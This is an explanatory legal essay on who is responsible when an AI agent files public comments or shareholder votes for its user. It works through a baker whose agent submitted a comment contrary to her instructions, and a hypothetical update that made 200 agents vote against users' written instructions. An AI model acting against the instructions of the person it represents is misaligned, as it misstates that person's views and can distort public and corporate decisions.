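Some scholars reject the Restatement's position. Kolt suggests a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a program becomes more autonomous. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would instead use agency law to identify harms for engineers to prevent, such as disloyalty and unauthorised acts.

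For the baker, the dispute matters mainly if her own agent made the mistake.

| | If the software is her agent | If the software is her tool |
|---|---|---|
| She never authorised it | Not her act | Not her act |
| The agent went beyond its mandate | Not her act, unless the agent had apparent authority | Her act, done by mistake |
| She changed her mind | Her act | Her act |

If the software is her tool, she sent comment 8,117, even if it doesn't say what she meant. She can correct it, but she can't say that somebody else sent it.

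California seems to take this view. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1159, state rulemaking law lets an interested person's "duly authorized representative" submit statements, but under SB 1159 that representative apparently can't be an AI system. The tool view is simple and gives users a reason to supervise their agents, but it is harsh on a user whose provider caused the error.

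The provider might be an agent even if its software isn't. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. They also argue that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties every agent to a legal person. The baker would then at least know whom to complain to, though Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own design.

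### Electronic agents and error correction

US contract law mostly avoids the question. The federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allow "electronic agents" to form contracts, and the uniform act allows this even if no person reviews the terms. The main requirement is that the program's act be legally attributable to somebody.

Under the uniform act, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can also avoid the result if the program had no way for her to prevent or correct it. She has to notify the other side promptly, follow their reasonable instructions about anything she received, and not have benefited from it. A shopper who mistakenly orders 11 mixers instead of one, on a site with no confirmation page, could use this rule.

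The baker probably couldn't, because her own agent made the error while dealing with the district. The rule is still a good model for public bodies. If a district's form doesn't show people the final text and ask them to confirm it, the district should be generous about corrections.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the refund within a week, but the airline refused.

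Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also found that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt, the customer, $650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid for the flights and the bereavement fare.

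The case is good support for the principle that a company can't blame its own software as if it were a separate party. But it is a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts. It is also little help in deciding the baker's responsibility to the district, because the tribunal based Air Canada's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, and the baker isn't selling the district anything.

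It might help her more against her provider if the provider had promised that the agent would follow her instructions. She would have to show that the promise was untrue, that the provider made it carelessly, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she suffered a loss, which would be the difficult part to prove.

### Why contract rules fit political speech poorly

Most of these rules were written to decide who pays when a deal goes wrong. Apparent authority protects a supplier who has already shipped the goods, and the rule on mistakes requires the buyer to return them. A public comment has no price, and the district loses very little if the baker disowns her comment. The harm may instead fall on other residents, who have no contract with anyone involved.

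If a seller has relied on a price, it can be fair to hold the buyer to it even though she didn't intend it, but nobody has a similar interest in holding the baker to an opinion she doesn't have. Apparent authority could reasonably decide whether the district acted properly in relying on her comment before she objected, but it is a poor reason to leave the comment uncorrected afterwards.

Contract rules suit shareholder votes better because a vote can approve a merger or remove a director, and other people need to know when the result is final.

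### Rights in Europe

If the baker lived in France, she could ask to have the comment corrected as inaccurate personal data, without having to prove any loss. Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. The organisation holding the data normally has a month to respond. It must also pass the correction on to anyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. She could use this right against both the provider that stores her profile and the public body that holds her comment.

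In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice said that a candidate can't use the right of correction to fix wrong answers, because the script accurately shows what he wrote. But the data would be inaccurate if somebody had mixed up the scripts and filed another candidate's answers under his name.

By analogy, a forged comment is inaccurate data about the baker, while a comment she approved in March is accurate even if she disagrees with it in May. An error by her agent falls in between. The safest remedy is probably to add a statement that the comment was never her view, without hiding what the public body received.

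Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, she can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. These rights would seldom help with a public comment, because board members make the final decision and it applies to ovens in general rather than to her. They might help if software alone rejected her comment as machine-written, but only if a court considered exclusion from a consultation a significant enough effect.

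Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of such a system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote, so a voting agent could qualify, though an agent that comments on oven rules probably doesn't.

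The oversight duty, like the logging duty, doesn't apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same list, so it will probably be of little practical use before then.

### US rules on false attribution

In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends something close to a withdrawal procedure. It says agencies should let people report comments filed in their names that they didn't submit, even after the comment deadline, and ask to have them removed from the online docket or made anonymous. The agency should note in the docket what it did. If it relies on a comment that it knows is falsely attributed, it should keep an anonymous version on file and mention this when it publishes the final rule.

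This is a sensible way to handle forgery, because an argument about the cost of ovens may be worth considering even if the person named never made it. But the Conference defines false attribution as naming people who did not submit the comment. That definition excludes a user who later changed her mind, and it is unclear whether it covers a comment that her own agent sent against her instructions. The recommendation is also only advice, and it is addressed to federal agencies, which don't include a California air district.

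The Conference also advises agencies to flag comments whose substance came from software, or to store them separately, which could be bad for honest users. In 2021 that mostly meant comments from bots, but today it would include one that the baker's agent wrote and she approved, so her genuine opinion could be stored apart from other people's.

SB 1159 gives her little more. It probably takes effect on 1 January 2027, since GovBuddy notes that most California laws start on 1 January of the year after they are signed. Its ban on knowing misrepresentation wouldn't apply to an honest user whose agent misstated her view. The section containing the ban gives the person named on a false comment no way to have it removed. The Assembly committee's staff weren't sure how much difference the original bill would make, since no agency was treating AI systems as people.

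### One contested comment, step by step

The baker should deal with comment 8,117 in roughly this order.

1. **Secure the record.** She saves the comment, her receipt, the agent's log and the version of her profile that the agent used. Moffatt's screenshot of the chatbot's answer was central evidence in that case. She can also request the district's own records of the submission, and California agencies generally have ten days to decide whether they will disclose them.
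2. **Revoke the mandate.** She cancels the credential and cuts off the agent's access to her accounts. If the agent is still sending comments, she should do this first. She shouldn't delete her account, because that could destroy the evidence.
3. **Notify the district.** She writes in her own words, gives the comment number and says which complaint she is making.
4. **Ask for a withdrawal or a correction note.** If somebody forged the comment, she asks the district to remove her name. If her agent got it wrong, a note beside the original is better, because people who have already read the comment can see what changed.
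5. **Complain to a regulator.** In the EU, this would be the data protection authority. In the US, she could report a forgery to the state attorney general, and a provider's false promises to the attorney general or the FTC.
6. **Go to court.** This is slow and expensive, and for one comment it is seldom worth it.

Her notice to the district could be short: "Comment 8,117 on docket 27-114 is not my view. I authorised an AI agent to oppose this rule, but the agent supported it. Please add a note and file the attached comment in its place."

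The district then has to check that the notice comes from her. Otherwise a campaign could withdraw its opponents' comments by writing in their names, as easily as it could forge comments. The Administrative Conference doesn't explain how agencies should check. A reasonable rule is to require at least as much proof of identity to withdraw a comment as to submit one. If the baker signed the original with her key, she can sign the withdrawal with the same key. But if someone forged the comment, she never had a key for it, so the district will have to contact her some other way.

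If she had merely changed her mind, she could skip most of these steps. She would change the agent's instructions and send the district a new comment.

Her options also depend on when she finds the mistake. Suppose comments close on 30 March and the board votes on 12 June.

| Complaint | Before 30 March | From 31 March to 12 June | After 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never authorised | Remove her name, and submit her own comment if she wants | Remove her name; the district may refuse a late comment | Remove her name, and ask whether the board relied on the comment |
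| Not this statement | Replace the comment | Add a note, and ask the district to accept the replacement late | Add a note |
| Changed her mind | Submit a new comment | Ask the district to accept a late comment, which it may refuse | Ask the district to change the rule |

Even before the deadline, the district's software would refuse a replacement comment under her credential, which allowed only one. She would need to get a new credential or submit the comment herself. A body that counts one comment per person should count the latest.

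After the comment deadline but before the decision, the district has good reason to be more willing to let her correct her agent's error than to let her change her mind. A replacement comment that restores the view she recorded in March doesn't give her a second chance to comment. If people could revise their comments after the deadline because they had changed their minds, everybody could wait to read their opponents' arguments and then respond.

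Regulators and courts can punish a provider more easily than they can correct a docket. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety. A win for the state wouldn't correct any comment already filed. A private claim faces the problems that Cheong and colleagues describe: several companies shape what an agent does, few leave evidence of their part in it, and the user has no contract with most of them.

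She could also challenge the rule itself. US courts expect federal agencies to respond to comments that raise significant issues, and state law often has similar requirements. Her case would be stronger if the district had ignored a serious objection she made in time than if it had counted her on the wrong side.

### When the group has already decided

The hardest case is a mistake discovered after a group has made its decision. The group can recount without the faulty comments or votes, reopen the decision or let it stand.

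A recount works when a fixed rule turns votes into a result. Suppose shareholders pass a motion by 5,160 votes to 4,840. The company behind one of the agents then discovers that a faulty update made 200 agents vote yes when their users had told them in writing to vote no. If the organisers remove the 200 votes, the motion still passes, by 4,960 to 4,840. If they change those votes to no, it fails, by 4,960 to 5,040.

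If k votes wrongly went to the winning side and the winning margin is M, removing them reverses the result only if k is greater than M. Switching them to the other side reverses it if 2k is greater than M. Here M is 320 and k is 200, so switching the votes would reverse the result but removing them would not.

Changing the votes is fairer when the instructions clearly required a no. When the instructions were vague, removing the votes is safer, because the organisers would otherwise be guessing what the users wanted. They could ask the 200 users how they had wanted to vote, but those users would know that they could overturn the result. Some users who had changed their minds might say that their agents had made a mistake. So the organisers should accept only evidence from before the result came out, such as an instruction in a tamper-evident log.

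With a secret ballot, they can't find the 200 votes to remove or change. They can only compare the number of affected voters with the margin, and hold the vote again if the error could have changed the result.

The effects of public comments are even harder to undo, because no formula connects the comments to the decision. Nobody can calculate how the board would have voted without the false emails in the Southern California gas-heater file, so the board could only correct the file and vote again.

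| Option | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recount | A fixed rule produces the result, and the faulty votes can be identified | Removing votes and changing them can give different winners |
| Reopen | The errors could have changed the result, or the stated reasons rely on them | People may already have acted on the decision |
| Let it stand, with a note | The errors could not have mattered, or the time for challenges has passed | The person misrepresented gets no practical remedy |

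How much it costs people to reopen a vote depends on what they have done since. If the district adopts its oven rule and bakeries spend thousands of dollars on electric ovens, a new vote could waste their money. Rejecting a rule forces nobody to buy anything, so reconsidering a rejection usually costs less.

A body that accepts input from agents should decide in advance how long its decisions can be challenged and which errors would reopen them. For example, it could allow challenges for 30 days and reopen a decision only if the proven errors were numerous enough to change a count or had affected the body's stated reasons. If it settled these questions case by case, the losing side would always have a reason to look for faulty agents, and the winning side would have a reason to ignore them.

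One comment among thousands would almost never meet that test. If the baker finds hers after the board has voted, she will probably get only a note in the file. She can still ask the district, in her own words, to amend the rule.
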